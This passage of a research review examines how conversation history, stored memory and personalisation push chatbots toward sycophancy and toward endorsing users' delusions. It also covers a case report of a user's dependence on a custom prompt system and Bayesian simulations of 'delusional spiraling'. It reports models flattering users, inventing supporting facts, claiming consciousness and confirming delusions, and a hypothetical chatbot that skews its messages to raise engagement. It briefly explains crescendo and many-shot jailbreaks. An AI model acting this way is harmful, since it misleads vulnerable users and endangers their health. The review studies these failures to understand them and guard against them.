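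Experiments on forbidden words offer some indirect evidence. In Rana's study, telling the model not to use a word made that word more likely in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes. Naming a word can therefore backfire, although most failures had another cause. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave a model tasks such as describing an Arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. The model never used the forbidden words, but its answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden subject than when the prompt didn't mention it. The researchers could also still detect the subject in the model's internal numbers.

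That trace was weaker than when they asked the model to include the subject, but stronger than when they didn't mention it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that the forbidden idea came back more strongly when longer distracting text followed the prohibition, while repetitive text helped the models avoid it. If the same is true of chats, an instruction from the first message may weaken as the conversation goes on.

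These studies all concern single words or ideas, and none varies how thoroughly an instruction describes a personal file. To test the effect of that detail directly, researchers could keep the file the same and compare a brief instruction, a detailed one, and one that is as long as the detailed one but describes nothing in the file. They would then count how many details from the file appear in the answers.

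### System A and the first 48 hours

The participant in the case report, who is also its first author, finished System A on 4 February 2026. System A was a set of prompts, about 23 kilobytes in total, meant to turn a chatbot into a "second brain". It had an analytical mode, an emotional mode that drew on a detailed portrait of the participant's inner life, and a "meta" mode for examining the system and its reasoning. The model had instructions to leave the emotional material out of the other modes, but all three modes shared one context window. The participant also kept old conversations and often had the model retrieve them.

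The participant worked through the night and in the morning told a close contact, "It can think for me, it can reflect for me." The report treats this as an early sign that the system, whose stated purpose was to support the participant's thinking, was already replacing it. Over the next 48 hours, the participant left decisions to the model and largely stopped reasoning independently.

Two people, whom the report calls Valentino and Giovanni, noticed something odd without knowing how the system worked. During a screen-sharing session on 6 February, the participant stopped answering Valentino and began typing Valentino's words into the chatbot. Valentino first thought this was a demonstration and realised it wasn't only after watching for longer. Valentino then tried to interrupt, but the participant resisted.

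The participant had meanwhile asked Giovanni for criticism, specifically because it would not come from an AI. Giovanni sent four critical points. In response, the participant wrote a new file to control the style of the system's output, had System A write a reply, and sent it without disclosing that System A had written it. Giovanni noticed a "bot quality" in the message but could not explain it.

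In what the report calls metacognitive co-option, a person uses insight into their own state to defend the loop with the chatbot instead of leaving it. On the evening of 6 February, the participant wrote that they had deliberately chosen a rapid and probably irreversible change in their own thinking. They could describe what was happening but carried on. The report distinguishes this from seeing a problem and failing to act, because in co-option outside pressure leads to a more elaborate defence, such as the new style file. If that is right, urging such a person to reflect more could improve the defence.

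The concept comes from this one case, and the paper presents its criteria for it as preliminary. A simpler reading of the exchange with Giovanni is that the participant was exhausted, had just built a writing tool, and used it to answer a difficult message without defending anything. The participant's insight also did some good, since it led them to ask Giovanni for help.

### Recovery and System B

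On the morning of 7 February, after taking 200 milligrams of quetiapine (an antipsychotic that causes drowsiness) and sleeping, the participant told Giovanni who had really written the reply. That evening the participant asked Valentino for help. Recovery took several more days, and Valentino still noticed chatbot-like phrasing on 9 and 10 February, when the participant already felt better. The participant also went back to System A several times, and ended the last session, in the early hours of 10 February, out of boredom.

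System B, which the participant built after 7 February, was slightly larger than System A, with four files and about 30 kilobytes of prompts. The main change was that switching modes required the participant to delete the current conversation and open a new one, which kept the emotional material out of the context window during analysis. The participant also removed passages that invited the model to speculate about their psychology. The drawback was that the model could no longer take feelings into account when analysing a problem. In its first documented productive use, on 11 February, System B helped draft an email to an AI researcher, and neither the participant nor the observers reported any unusual behaviour. The participant later abandoned System B after concluding that no design can stop a user who wants to get around it.

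The authors see the contrast between the two systems as support for context separation, but the support is weak. The participant was both the subject and the main analyst, and already held the theory later used to interpret the events when they happened. Valentino also became a co-author but took no part in the analysis. The messages from the time and the two observers make it fairly credible that the behaviour occurred, but they can't show that a leak between modes caused it.

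The participant also has bipolar I disorder, which causes episodes of mania. During these episodes, people often sleep little and act with unusual confidence. The authors acknowledge that they can't rule out such an episode. Sleep loss alone might explain part of the behaviour, and the recovery could have come from sleep, the drug, contact with friends or the natural end of an episode.

It is hard to accept the authors' claim that they compared the two systems under identical user conditions. By the time the participant used System B, they had slept, taken medication and lost interest in System A. They used System B only briefly, and it differed from System A in more than its separate conversations. The participant also kept recovering while returning to System A. If a leak between System A's modes had been enough to cause the collapse, those sessions would probably have brought the collapse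 back.

The report lists its evidence as messages between the participant and the observers, the prompt files, and the observers' accounts. A more basic gap is that it doesn't list the conversations with the model, so a reader can't check whether the emotional material affected the answers in meta mode, or how often. The argument from attention follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the case, but the case can't show how much a weight above zero matters in practice.

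The separation in System B also had limits. A prompt file instructed the model to stop answering and display a notice until the participant deleted the conversation, so enforcement again depended on an instruction in the context window and on the participant's cooperation. According to the same file, every new conversation starts with no earlier context, which isn't always true in a product with memory.

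## How conversation history and stored memory change later answers

Many people continue one conversation for weeks, and a product's memory can bring text from old conversations into new ones. Researchers test how this earlier text affects a model's answers by asking the same question with and without it.

Several of these experiments concern delusions, false beliefs that a person holds firmly against strong evidence. Such cases are rare. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these cases. But when a user has a delusion, it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer has got better or worse, which is harder with Anna's suspicions about Tom.

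### How a model builds on its own earlier answers

A model learns general knowledge and habits in training, and the text in the context window affects which of them appear in an answer. A model given several examples of a pattern will usually continue it, even though its weights don't change, which researchers call in-context learning. In a chat, these examples include the model's own replies. If ten replies in a row have taken Anna's side, the eleventh will probably do the same rather than question her account of Tom.

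Mistakes, invented facts and quirks of style in a model's earlier answers can also reappear in later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares complete conversations with versions that leave out the model's earlier answers. It calls this problem "context pollution" and reports cases, even in GPT-5.2, where leaving out the earlier answers avoided it. The published cases include maths, coding and creative writing, but they are selected examples, so they can't show how often this happens.

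The same tendency can preserve a good response. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated chat in which a user becomes attached to a model and talks of joining it in its world. The model treats this as a possible sign of suicide and gives contact details for professional help. It repeats the advice as the delusion grows, and by the twelfth turn it urges the user to call an emergency line immediately. In another scenario, the user plans a cult but calls it a commune or retreat. All the models did badly in this scenario, and the one in the reviewed chat kept giving clear instructions as the plan grew more worrying.

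Nicholls and colleagues see a similarity between conversations with people who are losing touch with reality and jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training. In a "crescendo" attack, the user begins with harmless requests and builds on the model's replies until it produces something it would have refused at the start. In "many-shot jailbreaking", the user fills the context window with examples of the forbidden behaviour, and the model becomes more likely to copy it with more examples. A conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality may have much the same effect on the model, even though that person isn't trying to trick it.

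### One growing delusion and five models

Nicholls and colleagues tested this with a single long conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. One researcher played "Lee", a fictional ChatGPT user who is depressed, feels detached from his surroundings and avoids other people. Over 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens, the conversation moved from philosophical speculation to the conviction that the world is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. Lee believed he had an administrator's power to edit reality.

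The researchers then wrote 16 new messages from Lee and sent them to five models through an API. In one, Lee wants support for stopping his psychiatric medication. In others, he asks whether to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, or how to cut off his family. Each model received 12 of the messages three times: with no history, after the first 50 turns of the transcript, and after all 116. The other four made sense only after the whole story, so they were sent only with the full transcript. When the history was included, each model continued the conversation as if Anima's replies were its own.

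Raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had produced them. The Risk score is the average rating for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI itself. The Safety score is the average rating for challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to outside help, and calming him down.

| Model | Average Risk | Average Safety | Statistically significant change as the history grew |
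|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose, Safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell slightly, Safety rose |

GPT-4o's Risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. GPT-5.2 improved instead, with its Safety score rising from 1.71 to 2.71 over the first 50 turns. Nicholls and colleagues place Grok among the models whose performance tended to get worse, but the evidence for Grok is weaker. Its Risk score was already 1.65 with no history, and the later rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

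Judging by the arithmetic, the scores for the full history include three test messages that the models received only at that stage, one of them a veiled message about suicide. Part of GPT-4o's last increase may therefore come from harder messages. The significance tests use only the 12 shared messages, so this doesn't affect them.

### Why the same history had opposite effects

In one test message, Lee asks whether the chatbot has been sending its replies directly into his mind. Gemini denied this when it had no conversation history but confirmed it when it had the full history. When Lee wanted to stop taking his mood stabilisers, Gemini urged him after 50 turns to continue, but the reason it gave was that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. Nicholls and colleagues call this "harm reduction within the frame", where the model discourages a dangerous act while supporting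 the belief that led to it. If Lee later decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, he would lose his reason to take the pills.

Gemini's failure probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge. When the researchers revealed in another test message that Lee was fictional and asked each model to assess its performance, Gemini replied that it had missed the signs of a mental health crisis and reinforced the delusions. GPT-4o defended the conversation. It seems that Gemini could assess Lee's condition well when asked, but the conversation history made it much less likely to do so in its ordinary answers.

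GPT-5.2 used the history as evidence about Lee's health. In one answer it quoted his earlier remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and called this a red flag for over-reliance. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it declined and instead drafted one that asked them for support. Without the history it had been more lenient, treating his claim to be the simulation's administrator as a metaphor and offering to help him write a "creative manifesto". Extra context can therefore also help a model recognise danger. A single strange message could be a joke or part of a novel, but that becomes less plausible after 50 turns.

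Claude often stopped the story, apologised for its part in it and encouraged Lee to contact other people. But in a few of its answers to the full history, it resumed the story. In one, Claude tried to stop Lee from recruiting followers but assured him that the log and their "resonance" were real.

Because the transcript was ready-made, the experiment shows how well a model recovers from a bad conversation, but not whether it would have let the conversation go bad. GPT-5.2, for example, might have stopped Lee at turn 10. The researchers also collected only one answer for each combination, though the answers were largely consistent when they repeated two of the combinations five times each.

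*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models, using a less controlled script, and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. The first objection is fair, but the other two are less convincing. Although the researcher improvised Lee's side of the conversation, all five models received the same transcript. Lee also came to see the chatbot as a conscious partner, and several test messages are about that belief.

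A bigger difficulty is that the later turns made the history both longer and more delusional. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge this and think an equally long but ordinary conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm, but they didn't test one.

### Newer models and real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers gave a model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They scored the reply, discarded it and continued with the original transcript, so the model's own replies never became part of the conversation history. GPT-5.1 scored the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. In earlier tests, this scoring method was about 78 percent accurate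 when compared with human judgements.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chats, mostly with GPT-4o | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |

The researchers chose excerpts in which the behaviour in question had occurred, so these rates don't apply to ordinary chats. They do show large differences between models on the same material. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed delusion-related behaviour, which includes claims to be sentient, in about half of their replies, while the older GPT-4 Turbo showed it in 32 percent. A low rate of bad behaviour also doesn't guarantee useful help. The small model Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm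 or violence in only 5 percent of the relevant replies.

Extra reasoning before the answer made no statistically clear difference to GPT-5.4. A larger Qwen model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. Nicholls and colleagues found something similar in Grok. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user seemed to be role-playing, but its replies never included a question to him about this.

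Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 again with earlier messages from the same conversations added before the excerpts. For each additional 100 messages, delusion-related behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, and expressions of friendship, romance or a special bond rose by about 6. The share of replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of the relevant replies, up from 30.0 percent.

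The model may copy bad replies already in the transcript, but this probably explains only part of the effect of a longer history. When Moore and colleagues controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, the length of the history still had an effect.

This seems to conflict with the study by Nicholls and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 became safer with more history. The two models may differ, but the studies also made different comparisons. Nicholls and colleagues started from an empty conversation, whereas Moore and colleagues started from excerpts and added the messages that preceded them. The first few dozen messages may make the user's condition clear, and hundreds more may gradually weaken the model's caution. Claude's Safety scores of 1.96, 2.79 and 2.47 would fit this pattern, although the final drop was not statistically significant. Neither study tested the same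 model from an empty conversation through several hundred messages.

### What a memory profile does to personal advice

Most users don't have delusions, but a milder effect could reach many more people. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 students at US colleges to replace their usual chatbot with the researchers' own for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in a single conversation. On average, students asked 90 questions each and their conversations were about 34,000 tokens long.

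The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They took the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and ask whether they were wrong, and chose only cases in which the forum had blamed the person asking. They counted an answer as "agreement sycophancy" if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators for 81.5 percent of 300 sampled answers.

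Each model answered the questions with no context and with three kinds of added text. The first was the student's own two-week conversation. The second was a memory profile extracted from that conversation, given with an instruction to personalise the answer. The third was a set of unrelated, machine-written chats about as long as the student's conversation.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the memory profile |
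|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

By these estimates, the share of answers in which Gemini found no fault with the user rose from less than a third without a profile to about three quarters with one. A profile of a student's questions about statistics homework or recipes would contain very little relevant to who was to blame in a stranger's quarrel, so the increase is hard to defend as better-informed advice.

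In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than the information about the user. They didn't test the instruction with an empty profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the information. The difference matters because a company could reword an instruction without deleting anything a user had chosen to save.

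The unrelated chats contained nothing about the students, but they also increased sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Some of the effect of the students' own conversations may therefore come from having more text of any kind in the context window. The Llama figures are less reliable because Llama produced nonsense with many of the long contexts, and the researchers excluded 55 percent of the unrelated ones and 38 percent of the students' own.

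GPT-5.1 is the main exception. Neither the conversations nor the profiles changed its rate by a statistically significant amount, although it still found no fault 41 percent of the time without any context. Jain and colleagues caution that other ways of personalising answers might affect it.

### Explanations that match the reader's politics

An answer can reflect a user's views without agreeing with anything she says, which Jain and colleagues call "perspective sycophancy". If a conservative and a liberal both ask for an example of an immigration policy without stating an opinion, a model could give each a policy that their own side supports. Neither is likely to notice, because each sees only one answer.

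The researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one possible US policy on each of ten subjects, such as abortion, taxes and trade. The models wrote the explanations with and without access to each student's conversation. The students saw the explanations in pairs, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each was to their own political views.

The conversation made no significant difference on average, although the students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48 percent of the pairs. The effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Each model described the student's views, and the student rated the description. GPT-4.1 Mini was reasonably accurate for 71 percent of the students and Claude for 45 percent. The policy explanations were closer to the student's views when the description was very accurate than when the model could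 infer nothing, by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude.

These shifts are small, and the result is a correlation among 38 people. Students whose politics are easy to infer may differ from the others in ways that also affect their ratings. Still, the result suggests that agreement sycophancy and perspective sycophancy need different tests, because unrelated text made some models more agreeable, but a model can't match a user's politics unless the context reveals them.

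### A stranger's conversation can have the same effect

If a profile affects a model's answers by revealing what a particular user wants to hear, someone else's profile or conversation should not have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), allows a partial test of this idea. The study counted only "inappropriate agreement", where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correction.

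Fourteen models answered 3,298 messages written for 953 invented people, each with a long conversation history. The context before the messages varied. Placing the person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations also raised it, whether they were with that person or a different one. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly.

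The result for a stranger's conversation is probably the most informative. Such a conversation contains no accurate information about the user, so the model can't be adapting to facts about her. Perhaps a personal chat sets a friendly tone that the model then continues. If so, correcting every error in a profile wouldn't remove the whole effect.

The 7-point increase is much smaller than the 45-point increase for Gemini in Jain's experiment. The Meta figure is an average over 14 models, some of which may have changed very little, and the two studies used different questions and definitions of sycophancy. Impersonal text also had different effects in the two studies, and it made three of Jain's five models more agreeable. This may be because Jain and colleagues used short chats about facts and writing tasks, in which an assistant is still helping someone, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues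 used analysis.

Neither study tested a commercial product's memory feature, which Jain's team couldn't access through an API. Neither study tested a mistake like the saved line about Tom, which a model could repeat even if it had no tendency towards sycophancy.

### The app and the API can give different results

These experiments used APIs, without the system prompts and safeguards that companies add to their apps. According to Nicholls and colleagues, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbots, found that a chatbot's app and API can give different outputs even when the model is nominally the same. The audit also found that one model's safety behaviour had reversed when the auditors retested it two months later. The interface can therefore affect the results, and companies can change it without telling anyone.

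DelusionEval may offer slight evidence of this effect. GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7 percent of its new replies, compared with 85.4 percent in the original chats, most of which were also with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues suggest that the original apps may have used a system prompt, stored memory or a different version of the model that their test lacked. If so, their results may underestimate how often models endorse delusions in real products.

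But a gap like this would appear even if the app made no difference. The researchers selected excerpts in which the original reply had shown the behaviour, and a second attempt at a reply selected this way will usually look less extreme. Some of the original chats were also with other or unidentified models. We can't tell from these figures how much of the gap, if any, comes from the app.

### Whether a longer context is harmful in itself

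Nicholls and colleagues conclude that a long history is more a stress test of the model's safety training than a danger in itself. Their averages mostly support this. With no history, GPT-5.2 had a Risk score of 0.33, GPT-4o 0.77, Gemini 0.90 and Grok 1.65. Adding the history widened the gap between GPT-5.2 and the other three, as we would expect if history amplifies a model's existing tendencies.

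The idea works less well for specific behaviours. With no history, Gemini often challenged Lee's beliefs and scored 1.75 out of 3 for doing so, but after 50 turns its score was 0.25. GPT-5.2 was sometimes too lenient at the start and became strict later. Someone who tested only the first message would have been too optimistic about Gemini and too pessimistic about GPT-5.2. The disposition that matters is how a model responds to a history, so a test has to include one.

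There is little evidence that length alone does much harm. Unrelated text made some models in Jain's study moderately more agreeable, but impersonal text had a small effect in the opposite direction in the Meta study. In three of Jain's five models, a short profile had a larger effect than a conversation of 34,000 tokens. The content of the text and the instructions accompanying it seem to matter more than its length.

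GPT-5.4 had some of the best results in DelusionEval, but it became less likely to discourage self-harm as the researchers added more of the conversation. Amplification is therefore also too reassuring as a general account, because it implies that a safe model will stay safe or become safer. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers could take one delusional conversation and pad it with different amounts of ordinary talk. Until someone does, a model's careful answer to a user's first message is weak evidence of how it will answer after several hundred messages.

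## How an agreeing chatbot can make a rational reader certain of a falsehood

The experiments on conversation history kept the user's messages fixed, so only the models could change. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a user whose belief changes while talking to a chatbot that follows one fixed rule.

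The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian. When she receives new evidence, she multiplies her odds for a claim by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. She never forgets anything or believes a claim because she wants it to be true. If a chatbot can mislead her, it can presumably mislead ordinary people too.

### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first she gives each answer a 50 percent chance. In the simulated world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

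1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 percent chance that she says so and a 40 percent chance that she calls them safe.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the result of a new study and a report of one child's reaction to a flu shot. Because vaccines are safe, each fact is reassuring with a probability of 3/5 and worrying with a probability of 2/5. If they were dangerous, it would be the other way round.
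3. The bot reports one fact. In an impartial round it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a round is sycophantic. The bot supports the user as readily when she calls vaccines safe as when she calls them dangerous, so it doesn't favor the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

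### How twelve confirmations produce near certainty

A "naive" user assumes that the bot is always impartial. For her, a worrying fact is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous, so each worrying reply multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Each reassuring reply divides them by 1.5. If she has received n more worrying replies than reassuring ones, then:

odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5ⁿ to 1

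One net confirmation raises her confidence from 50 to 60 percent, and six raise it to 92 percent. She needs twelve to pass 99 percent, which means odds of 99 to 1, because eleven give odds of about 86 to 1 and twelve give about 130 to 1.

An impartial bot rarely produces a lead of twelve, because 60 percent of its replies are reassuring. The chance that it ever does is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent. A sycophantic bot that is allowed to invent facts can always supply a worrying one. A sycophantic bot limited to true facts can still choose between two each round. Both are reassuring in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 percent of rounds, so it can report a worrying fact in the other 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for an impartial bot.

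By the same arithmetic, the bot can find a reassuring fact in 84 percent of the rounds in which the user calls vaccines safe. While she is undecided, she voices each opinion half the time, and 40 percent of the bot's replies are worrying on average, the same as with an impartial bot. The bot's selection of facts starts to mislead her when she leans towards believing vaccines are dangerous, because she then voices that opinion more often and hears more worrying facts. Above a certain level of belief, most replies are worrying, and the average reply pushes her further from the truth. The table gives this tipping point, calculated from the model's likelihoods.

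| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point if the bot may invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None |
| 0.2 | 90% | None |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 52.5% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 71% |

A user below the tipping point can still cross it through a run of bad luck. This helps explain why the simulated users polarise. With the inventing bot at a rate of 0.8, some quickly become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

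### Results with two safeguards

At a rate of 1, half of the naive users spiral, because the replies of the agreeing bot that invents facts carry no information about vaccines and the two outcomes are equally likely. Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate above zero, so agreement adds to the harm done by false information.

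They then tested two safeguards. One limits the bot to true facts, much like a chatbot that has to look up and cite its sources. The other tells the user how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not how often the bot replies that way. She starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates her estimate during the conversation.

| User | Bot | Rates at which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot |
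|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent facts | All rates above zero |
| Naive | True facts only | From 0.1 upwards |
| Informed | May invent facts | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Informed | True facts only | From 0.2 upwards |

Both safeguards made spirals less common, and informed users did better than naive ones even when the bot reported only true facts. But the effect remained with either safeguard alone and with both together.

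For the informed user, the remaining effect has to be small, because she understands everything about the bot except the rate. If she starts at 50 percent, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood only after seeing evidence that is 99 times as likely under the falsehood as under the truth, and such evidence is rare when the truth holds. Averaged over the rates she considers possible, she can become that sure in at most about 1 percent of conversations. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5 percent of naive users were deluded at a rate of 0.8, while the figure for informed users stayed below 0.2 percent at every rate. The informed users had at most 1,500 conversations per setting, so only a handful ended in delusion, too few to test the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found.

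The large effects therefore depend on the naive user, who reasons perfectly from a false assumption. She remains certain that the bot is impartial, however often it agrees with her. Whether she still counts as "ideal" is debatable. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a very small increase could affect many people, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million.

Konigsberg also had each user talk to a friend for ten rounds after the chatbot conversation. The friend's average confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower if the bot had been fully sycophantic than if it had been impartial. For friends of informed users, the drop was 9.8 points. The two drops are probably similar because informed users stay undecided and do little to raise a friend's confidence in the truth, while naive users become certain of either the truth or the falsehood, and their effects on friends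 cancel out on average. Konigsberg instead argues that an informed user's moderate views don't put the friend on guard, but the simulated friend trusts everyone equally, so this can't explain the result.

### Why moderate sycophancy is harder to detect

An undecided user voices each opinion about half the time, so an impartial bot agrees with her in about half of the rounds. A fully sycophantic bot that may invent facts agrees every time. If the bot supports her when she calls vaccines dangerous in one round and safe in the next, she has good reason to suspect sycophancy. An impartial bot would agree in ten straight rounds only about once in a thousand tries. She then discounts the replies, and her confidence in either opinion stays close to 50 percent.

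At a rate of 0.5, the bot agrees with her about 75 percent of the time. She needs longer to distinguish that agreement from luck, and she has reason to keep listening because half of the replies are honest. She can therefore collect misleading evidence before she knows how far to discount it. In the simulations, spirals among informed users became less common once the rate reached 0.6.

Sycophancy is harder to spot when the bot can state only true facts. Even at a sycophancy rate of 1, such a bot agrees with an undecided user only 74 percent of the time, about as often as a bot that can invent facts does at a rate of 0.5. This fits the finding that the truthful bot misled informed users more than the inventing bots did. Chandra and colleagues also suspect that selected facts leave weaker statistical traces than invented ones.

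The bot's bias towards agreement becomes even harder to detect as she grows more certain. She stops voicing the other opinion, so constant agreement is also what she would expect if she were right. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) suggests starting several separate conversations from an undecided position, leaning slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the bot supplies conflicting evidence.

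A chatbot can influence even a user who knows its exact strategy. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, and their standard example is a prosecutor who wins more convictions even though the judge knows how the prosecutor selects evidence. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies the idea to an emotional support chatbot that benefits whenever the user engages with it. Suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of being in a bad emotional state and wants to engage only if the chance is at least 50 percent. The chatbot says "bad state" whenever the user is in one, and also in a quarter of the cases where the user is fine. The message then appears 40 percent of the time and is right in half of those cases, which just meets the user's threshold for engaging. An honest chatbot would get engagement only 20 percent of the time, so this one doubles its engagement even though the user's beliefs are accurate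 throughout. It chooses its messages to increase engagement, whereas the bot in Chandra's model only agrees.

### A loop that runs through the reader alone

In a sycophantic round, Chandra's bot needs only the user's latest opinion and the two facts. Her level of confidence makes no difference to its choice, because the same fact best supports her opinion however confident she is. Clearing the bot's context window after every round would leave spirals exactly as common. Her belief would still build up from round to round and shape each opinion she gives the bot. Clearing the window wouldn't protect the informed user either, since she talks to the same bot.

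When Anna opened a blank chat, she brought back her belief about Tom by typing it in again. In Chandra's model, a belief reintroduced like this can grow stronger each time, even if the chatbot has no conversation history or stored memory and the user makes no mistake in weighing its replies.

Real chatbots do use the conversation history, and some become more likely to support a delusion as that history grows. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), copies of GPT-4o-mini played both user and chatbot in 300 simulated conversations, and paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits real chat logs better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. Clearing the context window could reset only the chatbot's side of such a loop.

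The user in Chandra's model would have to keep her opinion from the bot to break the loop. If she only asked what the evidence on vaccines shows, a sycophantic bot would have no opinion to agree with.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, propose a remedy that changes the user's belief directly. They tested it in an adapted version of Chandra's simulation, run for 50 turns at a sycophancy rate of 0.9. Without the remedy, 53.6 percent of simulated users became more than 90 percent confident in the suspect claim, for example that a neighbour is a spy. With "belief versioning", the system saved a copy of each user's belief while it was still moderate and restored it when the user seemed to be resisting correction, and the share fell to 9.0 percent. But software can't save and restore a real person's beliefs, and their test with GPT-4o doesn't overcome this limitation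 because the user was still simulated.

Beaumaster and Schrater also point out that someone who wants the truth and someone who wants validation may type the same sentence, so the bot can't tell them apart. In a simulation with both types and some correction, 0.8 percent of truth-seekers and 38.7 percent of validation-seekers reached extreme beliefs. Much of this gap follows from the assumption that validation-seekers undo 60 percent of each correction.

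### Outside evidence and forgetting

Chandra's user learns about vaccines only from the bot. Suppose she also received honest facts from elsewhere, each as weak as the bot's. On average, three of every five would be reassuring and two worrying, leaving a net of one fact in favor of the truth. She would therefore need five such facts to cancel one sycophantic reply.

Real-life evidence is often much stronger. If Tom sent Anna a friendly note about the budget, and such a note were 100 times more likely to come from someone who wasn't annoyed than from someone who was, it would cancel out eleven confirmations. The model is therefore most worrying when all the evidence is weak, and less so when the reader can settle the question with a phone call.

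Forgetting also slows the spiral. Suppose the user's lead of worrying replies shrinks by a tenth before each new reply. Even if every reply is worrying, the lead can't exceed ten, which corresponds to 98.3 percent confidence. She never meets the official definition of a catastrophic spiral, but 98 percent confidence is probably enough to make her cancel a vaccination.

Ghosh and colleagues include both factors in a rival model, which tracks the logarithm of the odds continuously. The user tends to drift back towards her usual view, while agreement pushes her further in the direction she already leans. The strength of this push is the product of the bot's tendency to echo her and her liking for flattery. If she has no initial bias and the push is below a certain threshold, she ends up undecided. Above the threshold, she settles into one of two stable beliefs, one true and one false.

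The equations imply a milder outcome than Chandra's model. At twice the threshold, her confidence settles at about 90 percent, and reaching 99 percent takes a push almost eleven times as strong as the threshold. Strong enough evidence can make the false belief unstable and bring her back from it. But in this model the bot selects the sources of evidence, and if it selects them to please her, they push her further toward the false belief. Ghosh and colleagues don't estimate the model's parameters from people, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a typical user is on.

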